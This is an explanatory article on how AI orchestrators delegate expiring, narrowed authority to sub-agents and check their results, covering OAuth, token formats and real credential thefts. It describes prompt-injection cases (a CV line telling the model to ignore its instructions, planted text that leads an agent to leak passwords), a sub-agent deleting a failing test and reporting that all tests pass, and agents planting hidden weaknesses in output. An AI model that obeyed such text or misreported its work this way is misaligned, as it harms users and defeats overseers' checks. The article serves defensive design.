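# Expiring authority and result checking when AI agents delegate to sub-agents

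## What does an orchestrator hand to a sub-agent, and what comes back?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as opening a file, running a command, querying a database or sending a message, and carries it out through a tool. Several agents can share a large job. The *orchestrator* splits the job, gives the parts to *sub-agents* to carry out, and combines their results. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a run at the AI company Anthropic in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

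*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of work. A sub-agent usually needs permission to access or change things that belong to someone else, and the orchestrator usually builds on the result without having watched the work. Making the permission expire automatically addresses the risk that the sub-agent will misuse it or still hold it weeks after the job. Checking the result before using it addresses the risk that the orchestrator will build on something wrong.

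### A repair that takes nine minutes

Suppose a developer asks an agent to get a software project ready for release. The agent, acting as orchestrator, runs the project's tests (small programs that check whether the code works as intended). One test fails, so the orchestrator asks a sub-agent to fix the failure. The code is in a Git repository, which keeps every version of the files and lets people work on separate lines of development, called branches, before merging them into the main one. At 10:00 the orchestrator gives the sub-agent write access to one branch for 15 minutes. At 10:09 the sub-agent returns a patch (a set of changes to the code) and reports "all tests pass".

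The permission in this example is a *grant*, in which one party allows another to perform named actions on named resources. The *scope* of a grant is the set of actions and resources it covers, here writing to one branch. The service that hosts the repository has no record of what the two agents agreed, so the sub-agent must present a *token*, data that the service accepts as proof of the grant. The token's *lifetime* is the time from its issue to its expiry, which here is at 10:15. The job took nine minutes, so the token still allows writing to the branch for six minutes after the work is done, unless someone withdraws the grant early (*revocation*).

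Tokens of this sort are older than AI agents. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person allow one application to act in another without sharing a password. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) describe the OAuth token as an expression of consent, scope and duration. They object that its contents stay fixed after issue, whatever happens later, and that the standard's designers never meant it for agents that delegate to other agents. In one of their examples, which is similar to the branch repair, an agent that has written some code asks a second agent, which handles such requests, to push the code to a repository.

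The developer gave the orchestrator access to the repository, perhaps to every branch, and the orchestrator passed on access to one. This narrowing is called *attenuation*. The receiver of a grant gets no more authority than the giver had, and preferably much less. The *delegation chain* is the sequence of grants from the developer through the orchestrator and the sub-agent to the service that finally acts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) adds the organisation that deploys the agent near the top of the chain, because a user may ask for something that the organisation's policy forbids. The paper uses the term "authority drift" for failed attenuation, where the permission at the end of the chain is broader, harder to trace, or less limited in time than the one the person gave.

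Much of what the orchestrator hands over is plain text. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes a set-up for Claude models in which an ordinary sub-agent starts with a fresh context. It gets its own standing instructions, the project's instruction file and one prompt from the orchestrator, but none of the orchestrator's conversation. If the developer has told the orchestrator not to change the date library, and the orchestrator omits this from the prompt, the sub-agent won't receive that instruction.

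A sub-agent also receives tools, which a developer can limit to a list, such as those for reading and searching files. Without a list, the sub-agent gets every tool that the software makes available to sub-agents. Anthropic also offers a setting that runs the sub-agent in an isolated copy of the repository. These settings matter because the token covers only part of what a sub-agent can do. A sub-agent with a command line and a database password from a configuration file can do much more than write to one branch, and the password still works after the token expires at 10:15.

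### Output, report and side effects

The delivery at 10:09 has parts that need different treatment. The patch is the *output*, which the orchestrator asked for. "All tests pass" is a *report*, a statement about the work. The sub-agent may also have caused *side effects*, which are other changes it made while working, such as deleting a file, sending a message or altering a database.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents already cooperate efficiently where they can treat one another like tools, with prompts going in and "responses and artifacts" coming out. Those two correspond to the report and the output, but they leave out side effects, which an orchestrator can easily miss. In Anthropic's set-up, the sub-agent's intermediate steps stay in its own context and only the final message reaches the parent. The application around the agents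 can log those steps, but if a sub-agent empties a database, the orchestrating model learns of it only if the sub-agent mentions it or something else breaks.

The output and the report can fail separately. If the sub-agent deletes the failing test instead of fixing the code, its report that all tests pass is true, but the patch is worthless. If the sub-agent writes a correct patch but runs only the one test it worked on, the same report is a guess that happens to be true. In both cases, an orchestrator that believes the report learns little about the patch.

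An *acceptance check* is a test that a result must pass before the orchestrator uses it, and the *verifier* is whatever performs the check: a program, another model or a person. In the branch example, the orchestrator could take a clean copy of the project, apply the patch, restore the original test files and run everything itself. Running is only one kind of check, and many results can't be run. A check can err by accepting a bad result (a *false acceptance*) or rejecting a good one (a *false rejection*). Tomašev and colleagues describe verification as the event that turns a provisional output into a settled one. The patch is provisional until the orchestrator merges it, because it sits on a side branch and the release does not depend on it. If the check fails, the orchestrator drops the patch, disregards the report and is roughly where it was at 10:00.

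Side effects are never provisional in this sense. Suppose the project's test set-up script clears a database shared with colleagues before each run, and the sub-agent ran the script at 10:06. Rejecting the patch at 10:10 does not bring the data back. A thorough check might discover the loss, and someone might restore a backup, but the harm has already happened, and often there is no backup. Tomašev and colleagues list a financial trade, a deleted database and an email to an outsider as effects that an agent cannot undo, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as ones it can. Surapani and colleagues make the same objection to systems that only log what agents do, because the log helps an auditor but arrives too late to stop an irreversible act.

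Control over side effects therefore has to come before the action. The Fermat run controlled what its agents did and also checked what they produced. Each helper had its own Git branch and worked without internet access in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. According to Martin, a classifier examined every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate grader checked the proofs that agents submitted to the main branch.

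Delivering an output can also have side effects. Pushing the patch to the branch changes the repository, which is usually harmless because Git keeps the earlier versions and nobody relies on the branch yet. But many projects run automatic jobs on every push, and those jobs execute the new code before anyone has checked it, sometimes with access to their own passwords.

### The confused deputy

A program that is not malicious and holds a valid grant can also do harm on a stranger's behalf. The classic account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

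Users at Tymshare could run a compiler that was stored in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler kept statistics about its own use in a file there, so the engineers had given it permission to write in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the billing data with debugging output because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX.

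The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did and used that right on the user's behalf, so nobody had to forge or steal anything. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's entitlements. It could not state which of the two it wanted to use for which file. The engineers added a way for programs to switch between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the *capability*, a single reference that both identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

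Neither expiry nor a result check would have protected the bills, because the licence was still in force when the compiler used it and the compiled program was presumably fine. A licence for the statistics file alone would have protected them, although a user could still have overwritten the statistics file by naming it. The token for one branch is somewhat like a capability, since it both names the place and authorises writing there. An orchestrator that lends out its own repository-wide token for convenience repeats the Tymshare compiler's problem, because the token also authorises writing to branches outside the task.

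### Prompt injection

Hardy's user could only misdirect the compiler through a file name, but an attacker can misdirect a language-model agent through almost anything it reads. *Prompt injection* is an attack that gets a model to follow text as an instruction when it should treat that text as material to work on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C describes a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate has no access to the system and only writes something that it will later read.

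Engineers solved a similar problem in databases, SQL injection, by writing queries so that the database can never mistake data for a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will get a comparable fix. A language model has no separate channel for commands; it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises builders to limit what the system can do by ordinary means that don't depend on the model's judgement. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that training models to resist lowers the attack's success rate, but they argue that even a few per cent is too much where actions are irreversible, because the attacker can try again.

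In the branch repair, the sub-agent reads an error log, some code and perhaps the documentation of a library that strangers maintain. Suppose one of them adds a sentence telling anyone who sees this error to copy the project's configuration file into the test folder. The sub-agent does so and pushes the change, which includes the passwords in that file. The repository host accepts it because the sub-agent's token is valid. In a worked example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a payment request, which the orchestrator passes to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The payment service pays because it receives a valid credential, which identifies the caller but doesn't show that a stranger's email prompted the call. Surapani and colleagues argue that the severity of such an attack depends on how much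 authority the agent can use at that moment and hardly at all on how clever the text is.

A sub-agent's report can also carry an injection up to the orchestrator, which reads the report like any other text and holds the wider grant. Anthropic's software now scans each final message before the parent reads it. The scan disarms imitations of the software's control tags and of the markers that open a conversation turn, but never deletes or rewords anything. It adds a warning line when it finds an imitation tag or a mention of permission settings. An ordinary sentence such as "the fix also needs the main branch updated, so please merge now" would match none of these patterns. Tomašev and colleagues list a worse variant, in which a malicious sub-agent aims its injection at the model that checks its work.

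David C passes on an attractive rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. A repair agent cannot fully follow this rule, because it has to write code in the same job in which it reads text from strangers, who have no right to write anything. It can instead have write access to a place where its changes have little effect until someone has reviewed them.

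### Why expiry and checking belong together

That compromise depends on both protections, the expiring token and the check on the result. Without the check, the token still expires on schedule at 10:15, but at 10:20 the orchestrator merges a flawed patch under its own authority. The flaw then runs with whatever permissions the finished product has, possibly for years, even though the sub-agent's token has expired. The flaw may be deliberate. Tomašev and colleagues warn of agents that complete a task successfully but plant a hidden weakness in the output for later use.

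Checking limits what a sub-agent's result can cause, but expiry is needed to limit what the sub-agent can do. If its token never expires, the sub-agent can still write to the branch a month after the orchestrator rejects its patch, and so can anyone who finds the token in an old log. A live token can also undermine the check. If the patch passes at 10:10, the sub-agent pushes another change at 10:11, and the orchestrator merges the branch at 10:12, it merges a change it never tested. To prevent this, the orchestrator has to merge the exact version it checked or revoke the grant before it starts checking.

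In a longer chain, each delegation repeats this work. If the sub-agent passes the test run to a third agent, it should hand over a still narrower grant, and it has to check what that agent sends back. In the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, the orchestrator then checks the sub-agent's own work and signed evidence that the sub-agent verified the third agent's work. Neither expiry nor result checking prevents harm that an agent does within its permissions and before the deadline. Only a narrower scope or a check before the action can help prevent that harm.

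## Why should delegated authority expire?

Delegated authority should expire because people and programs often fail to withdraw permissions at the right moment, and withdrawals do not always take effect. These failures have several unrelated causes. If withdrawal were reliable, expiry would add little. In the branch repair, the orchestrator could give the sub-agent write access with no end date and withdraw it when the patch arrives at 10:09, which would also close the six-minute gap before 10:15.

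### The task ends and the permission stays

The repository host can't detect that the repair is over. Surapani and colleagues point out that an OAuth scope such as "files.read" specifies a kind of action but can't specify that the permission should end when the task does. Someone has to tell the host, but the sub-agent has finished, the orchestrator has moved on to the next part of the release, and the developer may not know that the token exists. If each of the 999 helpers in a run like Anthropic's Fermat proof held its own token, someone would have to remember to withdraw all 999.

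A forgotten token can do harm if an agent finds and uses it. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that agents try many routes to a goal and may find "orphaned credentials", even when their own permissions are narrow. An agent working on Thursday could then use a token that Monday's repair left in a log, although nobody gave it that token. With an expiry time, the permission ends even if everyone forgets about it, and anyone who still wants it has to ask again.

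### The reasons for the permission change

Whoever grants authority decides based on what they know at the time. Suppose that at 10:05 a colleague connects the branch to a demonstration site that customers can see. Write access to the branch was nearly harmless at 10:00, but the same token now lets the sub-agent change a public page.

The agent can change too. Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger revocation, including a cancelled job, a new prompt or model, tampering with the agent's memory, and an unusual pattern of calls. They also describe an agent that was approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments. The agent picks up tools as it runs, without anyone deploying new code, so the old approval now covers an agent that can do much more.

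Anyone who notices such a change can revoke the grant. Expiry helps when the change goes unnoticed, because the grant comes up for renewal at a known time. This works only if a person or a policy actually reconsiders the grant then. A system that automatically approves every renewal request loses this benefit, though it may keep others.

### A stolen token works for as long as it is valid

Many tokens are *bearer tokens*, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. Fisher and Galluzzo observe that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent carrying them across networks and tools makes a leak more likely. Copying a token leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

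A stolen token stops working when it expires, even if nobody has noticed the theft, whereas someone has to discover the theft before they can revoke the token. A token that leaks into a log at 10:07 and expires at 10:15 is useless to someone who reads the log that evening. The risk added by each extra hour of validity depends on how often tokens leak and how quickly people notice.

### A withdrawal may never take effect

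Even a company that knows about a leak can fail to end the access. Cline makes an AI coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public registry of software packages. On 9 February 2026, a security researcher publicly disclosed a weakness that exposed Cline's publishing credentials. The company began replacing them but deleted the wrong npm token. The registry's management page then showed no active tokens, so Cline believed it had finished. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), somebody used the surviving token on 17 February to publish a version that also installed an unrelated program on users' machines. The program was legitimate, but Cline took about eight hours to publish a corrected version and revoke the right token. If the exposed token had been valid for only one day, it would have expired a week before anyone used it, even though Cline deleted the wrong one.

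Computer scientists met a simpler form of this problem long before AI agents, in systems where no one was malicious but the network was unreliable. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed a time limit as the solution. In the paper, workstations shared a file server and kept local copies of the files they had read to avoid fetching them again. When one workstation wanted to change a file, the server first had to warn the others that held copies, because the change would make those copies out of date.

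When a holder does not answer, the server can't determine whether it has crashed or is running normally behind a broken connection and still showing its user the old copy. If the server goes ahead with the change, somebody may act on outdated data, but if it waits for a reply, it may wait forever.

A *lease* from the server lets a workstation rely on its copy of a file for a fixed term only. Suppose a workstation reads a file at 10:00:00 and gets a ten-second lease. It can use the copy until 10:00:10 without checking with the server, and it can contact the server to extend the lease. At 10:00:04, another workstation requests a change to the file. The server requests the leaseholder's approval and, if it is given, makes the change at once. If no reply comes, the server waits until 10:00:10 and then makes the change. The unreachable workstation, if it is still running, stops using its copy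 when its own clock reaches 10:00:10, so the lease ends on both sides without a message crossing the broken connection.

A failure therefore causes a delay of at most one term. Gray and Cheriton write that "Non-Byzantine failures affect performance, not correctness", meaning failures in which machines crash or messages vanish but no machine misbehaves. Short terms keep the delay small, and they found through analysis and measurement that terms of around ten seconds performed well. The scheme also needs clocks that nearly agree, because a workstation whose clock runs slow will keep using its copy after the server has changed the file.

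An expiring token improves on this idea by having the repository host enforce the deadline. Gray and Cheriton's workstation has to honour the deadline itself, which a hijacked agent would not do. With a token, the host checks the expiry time and refuses late requests, even if the holder is dishonest. Expiry also helps when the orchestrator fails before it can withdraw the token. If the orchestrator crashes at 10:08, nothing is left to notify the host that the job is over, but the token still stops working at 10:15.

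### Authorization decay

Developers care whether a sub-agent still needs a permission and still deserves it, and an expiry time only approximates this. Surapani and colleagues use the term *authorization decay* for authority that was once valid but has become stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work went on. For example, the user may have changed the instructions, or a file may have become more sensitive. The researchers argue that token expiry deals with only part of this problem, because a token can expire before the task ends or stay valid after it.

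In the branch repair, the token outlasts the task by six minutes. If the repair had needed 20 minutes, the token would have expired before the work was finished. The sub-agent would then have requested a new one, and the issuer would have received a request for write access without the reasons for the original grant. The issuer would have had to either leave legitimate work unfinished or repeat the approval without anyone reconsidering it.

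Surapani and colleagues propose judging each action by more than the token's remaining time. The service, or a gateway in front of it, would also check whether the task is still open, when a person approved it, how far the work has got and how many times the agent has used the grant. An action that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth, after several delegations. In the branch repair, the grant could end at 10:15, after one push, or when the orchestrator reports the job done, whichever comes first. The expiry time would still end the grant if the other signals failed.

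Expiring authority needs mechanisms that most services lack, and it can backfire. If an agent keeps stopping to ask for approval, people start choosing options like "remember my approval", which recreates the standing permission that expiry was meant to remove. Surapani and colleagues derive all this from a literature review, so they give no estimate of how often decay causes harm.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

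The largest well-documented theft of this kind involved Drift, a chatbot that the software company Salesloft offered to businesses for their websites. Many of them connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. According to a company statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

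Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that intruders used the stolen tokens from as early as 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. They exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems and searched it for passwords and access keys. Tokens for Drift's email connection also let them read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

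Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of hundreds of victims, published a log of the intrusion. The intruder first logged in with the stolen credential at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and listed the kinds of data in the system. Over the next two days, the intruder studied how Cloudflare organised its support cases and looked up the limits on data requests. After staying away for nearly 48 hours, the intruder came back on 16 August to count the cases. On 17 August, four and a half days after the first login, the intruder copied the text of the cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds.

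The access ended on 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. That was three days after the intruder's last activity at Cloudflare, which learned of the problem on 23 August.

A short lifetime might not have helped. Neither Google nor Cloudflare states how long the stolen tokens were due to last, but Larsen and colleagues mention that the revocation covered both access tokens and refresh tokens. An application shows an *access token* to the service, and it exchanges a *refresh token* for new access tokens when the old ones expire. If the thieves had working refresh tokens, a one-hour lifetime on the access tokens would have changed very little.

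If the intruder had instead held only a one-hour access token that it could not renew, the token would have expired by 23:14 on 12 August, and the next login, at 19:33 the following evening, would have failed. Acting as it did, the intruder would not have obtained Cloudflare's support cases. But the export took under four minutes, so an intruder who knew about the deadline could have skipped most of the reconnaissance and copied everything in the first hour. A short lifetime would also have helped little if the intruders could return to Drift's systems for new tokens. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that Salesloft had still not explained what the attackers did in its environment.

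The stolen data provides the strongest case for expiry here. Customers had pasted secrets into their support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens (credentials that let programs use its services) in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no suspicious use. Support records can be kept for years, so a token that expires within a day of a customer pasting it is nearly always useless by the time a thief reads it. On 9 August, the same intruder had tried to validate a Cloudflare token from an unknown source, but the token was invalid and the attempt failed.

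Cloudflare now changes the secrets for its Salesforce connections every week. This is an improvement, but a weekly change, timed at random, would have had only about a two-in-three chance of falling between the first login and the export. A chatbot needs access every day, so someone or something has to keep renewing it. A sub-agent with a nine-minute job doesn't need renewals, so its access can expire when the job ends.

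### Objections

One objection is that expiry does not limit the scope of delegated authority, as a 2026 theft from the start-up Context AI illustrates. The company had offered an office product in which AI agents could act in users' other applications. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) reports that an intruder probably stole users' OAuth tokens and appears to have used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web-hosting company. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker moved from the employee's account into Vercel's systems and read settings that customers had stored there, which can include passwords and keys.

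A grant needs attenuation, which limits what it permits, as well as expiry, because an hour of "Allow All" may be enough for an agent to collect other credentials that last for years. Short grants are also easier to narrow. A token for a month's work must cover everything the agent might need in that month, while a token for one repair can cover a single branch.

Another objection is that most of the harm can happen before the deadline. The Cloudflare export would easily fit within a 15-minute lifetime, as does clearing the database in the branch repair. A cap on the number of uses, a narrower scope and checks before the action can help. Expiry still stops harm that takes longer than the token's lifetime, such as when an attacker finds the token too late or needs time to explore, wait for a quiet moment or come back for more.

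The objection about renewal is the hardest to answer. If an agent can get a new token whenever the old one expires, an attacker who controls the agent can too, so expiry provides almost no protection. Some systems bind a token to a secret key, so a copied token is useless to anyone who can't prove they have the key. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend this to protect against token theft, but it doesn't help when the attacker controls the agent that holds the key.

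As a partial answer, Surapani and colleagues suggest separating the credential that identifies an agent from the authority to act. The sub-agent can prove at any time which program it is, but that proof alone gives it no authority. For each grant, it must apply to an issuer, which checks the user, the policy and the requested action. In the branch repair, the issuer could refuse renewal once the orchestrator has closed the task, and could set a final deadline that no renewal can pass. An attacker would then lose access when the job ends, at the latest. While the job is running, however, a hijacked sub-agent looks much like a slow one, so the issuer may well renew its token unless it has information that distinguishes the two.

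### NIST on the lifetime of agents' credentials

NIST first raised the matter in February 2026, when its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked the public whether the data that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

NIST's August post draws on the replies and takes a clearer position. Fisher and Galluzzo write that long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get an agent working, but that their loss and misuse have caused many serious security incidents. Organisations commonly deploy short-lived agents, they write, but not all realise that the agents' credentials and permissions need to be just as short-lived. They think existing standards, including OAuth, already let organisations issue tightly scoped tokens that work only at a named service.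 The post ties a credential's lifetime to the agent's rather than giving a figure in minutes or hours. That rule is sensible for a sub-agent that exists for one repair, but weak for an orchestrator that runs for months.

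## How is an expiring grant made and passed from agent to agent?

An expiring grant begins with a request to an *issuer*, a server that the repository host trusts to decide who gets access. In the branch repair, the issuer writes the limits of the grant into a token, and the host enforces them each time the sub-agent pushes code. To pass on less access than it holds, an orchestrator can request a narrower token from the issuer. With some kinds of token, it can also narrow its own copy without contacting any server.

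### From request to refusal

At 10:00 the orchestrator proves its identity to the issuer and requests 15 minutes of write access to one branch for the sub-agent. The issuer checks that the developer has this access and that the organisation's policy lets agents use it. It then creates the token, often a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is a short text containing labelled statements, called *claims*, and a digital signature. The claims would list the issuer, the developer whose authority the sub-agent is using (the *subject*), the service that should accept the token (the *audience*), the scope, and the issue and expiry times.

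The issuer computes the signature from the claims with a private key, and the host checks it with the matching public key. If anyone changes the expiry from 10:15 to 11:15, the check fails.

When the sub-agent pushes its patch at 10:09, it includes the token. The host checks the signature and the audience, compares the expiry with its own clock, and confirms that the scope covers writing to this branch. If any check fails, the host refuses the push. A push to the main branch at 10:09 would fail on scope, and a push to the right branch at 10:16 would fail on expiry. The audience check matters when an agent uses several services. If the sub-agent also has a token for a test service, dishonest operators of that service can't use the token they receive to write to the repository.

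The host can do all this without contacting the issuer. That keeps the checks fast, but the host can't detect whether the issuer has withdrawn the grant since 10:00. Some issuers hand out random strings instead, and the host has to query the issuer to find out what each string permits. The issuer can then cancel a token immediately, but each check requires a network request.

If the sub-agent is still working at 10:15, it has to request another token, and the issuer can create one with a later expiry or refuse.

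### Clock error

The host compares the expiry time with its own clock. If that clock is 90 seconds slow, the token works until 10:16:30. Many services also add a tolerance, because a slightly fast clock would otherwise cause them to reject valid tokens. The JWT standard permits a small tolerance, usually no more than a few minutes.

A one-minute tolerance makes little difference to a 15-minute token, but it matters for very short ones. Ibrahim and Li give "expires in 10 seconds" as an example of a condition a delegation could include. With the same tolerance, that delegation could be accepted for up to 70 seconds.

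Clock errors don't add up along a delegation chain if each token states its deadline as a time of day and each agent copies that deadline or sets an earlier one, because only the host's clock determines when the token stops working. If agents instead passed on the time remaining, such as "five more minutes", each slow message would push the real deadline back a little.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

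The Salesloft Drift thefts showed that a thief's access can outlast the stated lifetime of an access token. An application sends its short-lived access token to every service it uses, but sends its refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens, only to the issuer. But an agent often stores both in the same place, so a thief who finds one may well find the other.

Suppose access tokens last 15 minutes and the refresh token lasts 30 days. A thief with the refresh token can obtain 2,880 access tokens in a row and so keep access for the full 30 days.

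One defence is to make each refresh token usable only once. Every renewal returns a new refresh token and cancels the old one, so if the thief and the real owner both try to use the same one, the issuer detects the second attempt and can cancel the whole series. This works well for a phone app that someone opens every day, but badly for a sub-agent that finished at 10:09 and will never renew again, because the thief's attempt is then the only one. For a nine-minute job, the issuer can leave out the refresh token. A sub-agent that needs longer must then ask the orchestrator, which is more likely to know whether the task is still open.

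### Binding a token to its holder

An issuer can make copies of a token useless by binding the token to a private key. In a standard called DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", the sub-agent creates a pair of keys and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the sub-agent uses its private key to sign a statement containing the address it is calling and the current time. If someone finds the token in a log at 10:12, three minutes before it expires, the host refuses their request because they can't sign the statement without the private key.

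Binding also changes how agents can delegate. An orchestrator can't just pass on a bound token, because the token is useless without the orchestrator's private key. It has to obtain a separate token for the sub-agent, which is a good time to narrow the scope. A careless orchestrator could still share its private key along with the original token.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity tied to a key and to facts that others can verify, such as a signature of its current code and model. A service would check those facts again at every critical operation. If someone swapped the model behind the sub-agent at 10:05, the next critical request should fail. The check would not detect a prompt injection, which changes neither the code nor the model.

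### Token Exchange records who acted

The usual way to exchange one token for another is OAuth *Token Exchange*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published in 2020 as RFC 8693. The orchestrator sends its own token and another that identifies the sub-agent to the issuer, which returns a new token for the sub-agent to use.

The subject of the new token is still the developer. An "act" claim names the sub-agent as the current actor, and a second "act" claim nested inside the first can name the orchestrator as the previous actor. If the sub-agent brings in a third agent, another exchange adds another layer. A related claim, "may_act", states in advance who is allowed to act for the subject. Without any "act" claim, the host's log would show only the developer, as if the developer had pushed the code personally.

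This record does not narrow an agent's permissions. The orchestrator can request a smaller scope, but RFC 8693 leaves the issuer to decide what the new token permits. An issuer could return a token that lists every agent correctly and still allows writing to every branch. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) distinguishes recording a delegation chain from attenuating it, and points out that each hop is a place where the scope should shrink and where an attacker may get in. Under RFC 8693, the old token's expiry may influence the new one's, but the standard sets no limit. The old token also stays valid after the exchange.

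The host can't use much of the record to decide on access either. Under RFC 8693, the only actor it may consider is the current one, and earlier actors "remain informational only" (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*). If the host distrusts an agent in the middle of the chain, the standard gives it no basis for refusing access.

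The record may also be false. The write-up *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes an attacker who has two genuine tokens and combines steps from both into a chain that never happened. The steps aren't signed individually, so a service can't tell that they come from different chains. But the issuer signs the whole token, so the attacker presumably also needs an issuer that accepts the combined chain without checking it against its own records.

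Several IETF drafts try to repair this. The June version from Prasad and colleagues defines six profiles, which are sets of rules for how successive exchanges should extend, disclose and validate the chain. An April draft from the IETF (2026) does the same and names agent protocols among the systems that need it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent a delegated actor. All of these are proposals, and the June draft lapses on 17 December 2026 unless it is renewed or replaced. A reliable chain would help an investigator work out later who changed the branch on Monday, but something else still has to limit what each agent can do.

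### Narrowing a token without the issuer

Changing a JWT breaks the issuer's signature, so the orchestrator can't remove a branch from it. Two other formats let the holder add restrictions that later holders can't remove.

The older format is the *macaroon*, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. It relies on a function called HMAC, which computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the repository host has a secret key K. It starts a macaroon by computing

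s₀ = HMAC(K, "token 4711")

and gives the orchestrator the message and s₀. To restrict the token to one branch, the orchestrator uses s₀ as the key for the next code, and then adds a deadline in the same way:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "branch = repair")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time before 10:15")

The sub-agent receives the three messages and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. It can add a further restriction by using s₂ as a key. It can't remove the deadline, because it would need s₁ and can't calculate it. The host knows K, so it can repeat the calculation, compare the final code with the one it received, and check that every restriction holds.

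The weakness is that the host must have K, and anyone with K can create new macaroons. If five services share the key, an attacker who breaks into one can forge tokens for the other four. Prakash (2026) makes this objection in *AIP* and also considers macaroon restrictions too simple for time limits and budgets. The claim about time limits is doubtful, since an expiry time is one of the most common restrictions developers add.

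*Biscuit*, a newer format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token, and each holder can append its own signed block. The host needs only a public key, so it can check tokens but can't create them. The blocks contain rules written in Datalog, a simple logic language. A rule might require the time to be no later than 10:15, and the host accepts the token only if every rule in every block holds.

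With both formats, the orchestrator can delegate in a fraction of a millisecond, even if the issuer is offline. But the issuer doesn't find out that the sub-agent exists, so it can't apply a policy to the sub-agent or refuse it. Neither format requires the orchestrator to narrow the grant, so it can pass on its own token unchanged. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes systems that choose the scope automatically by comparing the meaning of the task with the meaning of the available permissions. A model may then make that choice, and if it picks too broad a scope, the cryptography will still enforce that scope.

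### Two rules for a child grant

When an agent makes a grant from one that it already holds, the new grant is the *child* and the old one is the *parent*. A sound system enforces two rules:

- The child's scope is a subset of the parent's scope.
- The child's expiry is no later than the parent's expiry.

Without the second rule, agents could easily evade expiry. At 10:14 the sub-agent could grant another agent an hour of access, and that agent could do the same at 11:13, so access could continue indefinitely even though every token expired.

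A system can reject or trim a request that breaks a rule. If it trims the request, the child gets only the part of the requested scope that the parent also has. The child's grant expires at the current time plus the requested lifetime, or when the parent's grant expires, whichever comes first.

Suppose the developer gives the orchestrator access to the whole repository from 9:50 to 10:30. At 10:06 the sub-agent brings in a third agent to run the tests and carelessly requests access to every branch for ten minutes.

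| Time | From and to | Requested | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | Developer to orchestrator | Read and write every branch, 40 minutes | Read and write every branch until 10:30 |
| 10:00 | Orchestrator to sub-agent | Read and write the repair branch, 15 minutes | Read and write the repair branch until 10:15 |
| 10:06 | Sub-agent to test agent | Read every branch, 10 minutes | Read the repair branch until 10:15 |

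Both rules change the last grant. The sub-agent has access only to the repair branch, so it can't pass on access to the others. A ten-minute grant starting at 10:06 would run until 10:16, one minute after the sub-agent's own token expires. At 10:20 neither the sub-agent nor the test agent can read anything, but the orchestrator still can.

The rules set only an upper limit on the access an agent can pass on. If the sub-agent had asked the system to give the test agent write access to the repair branch, the system would have done so, because the sub-agent has write access. On timing, the rules cover only the deadlines in the tokens, not early withdrawal, so if the developer withdraws the orchestrator's grant at 10:08, the other two tokens may keep working until 10:15.

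### The Agent Identity Protocol

In March 2026, Prakash published the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which builds both rules into a Biscuit-format token that agents can pass along a chain. The person or system that starts the work signs the first block, which sets the widest scope, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations (three by default). Each agent that delegates appends a block with its own signature. That block names the giver and the receiver, narrows the scope, and must state why the agent is delegating.

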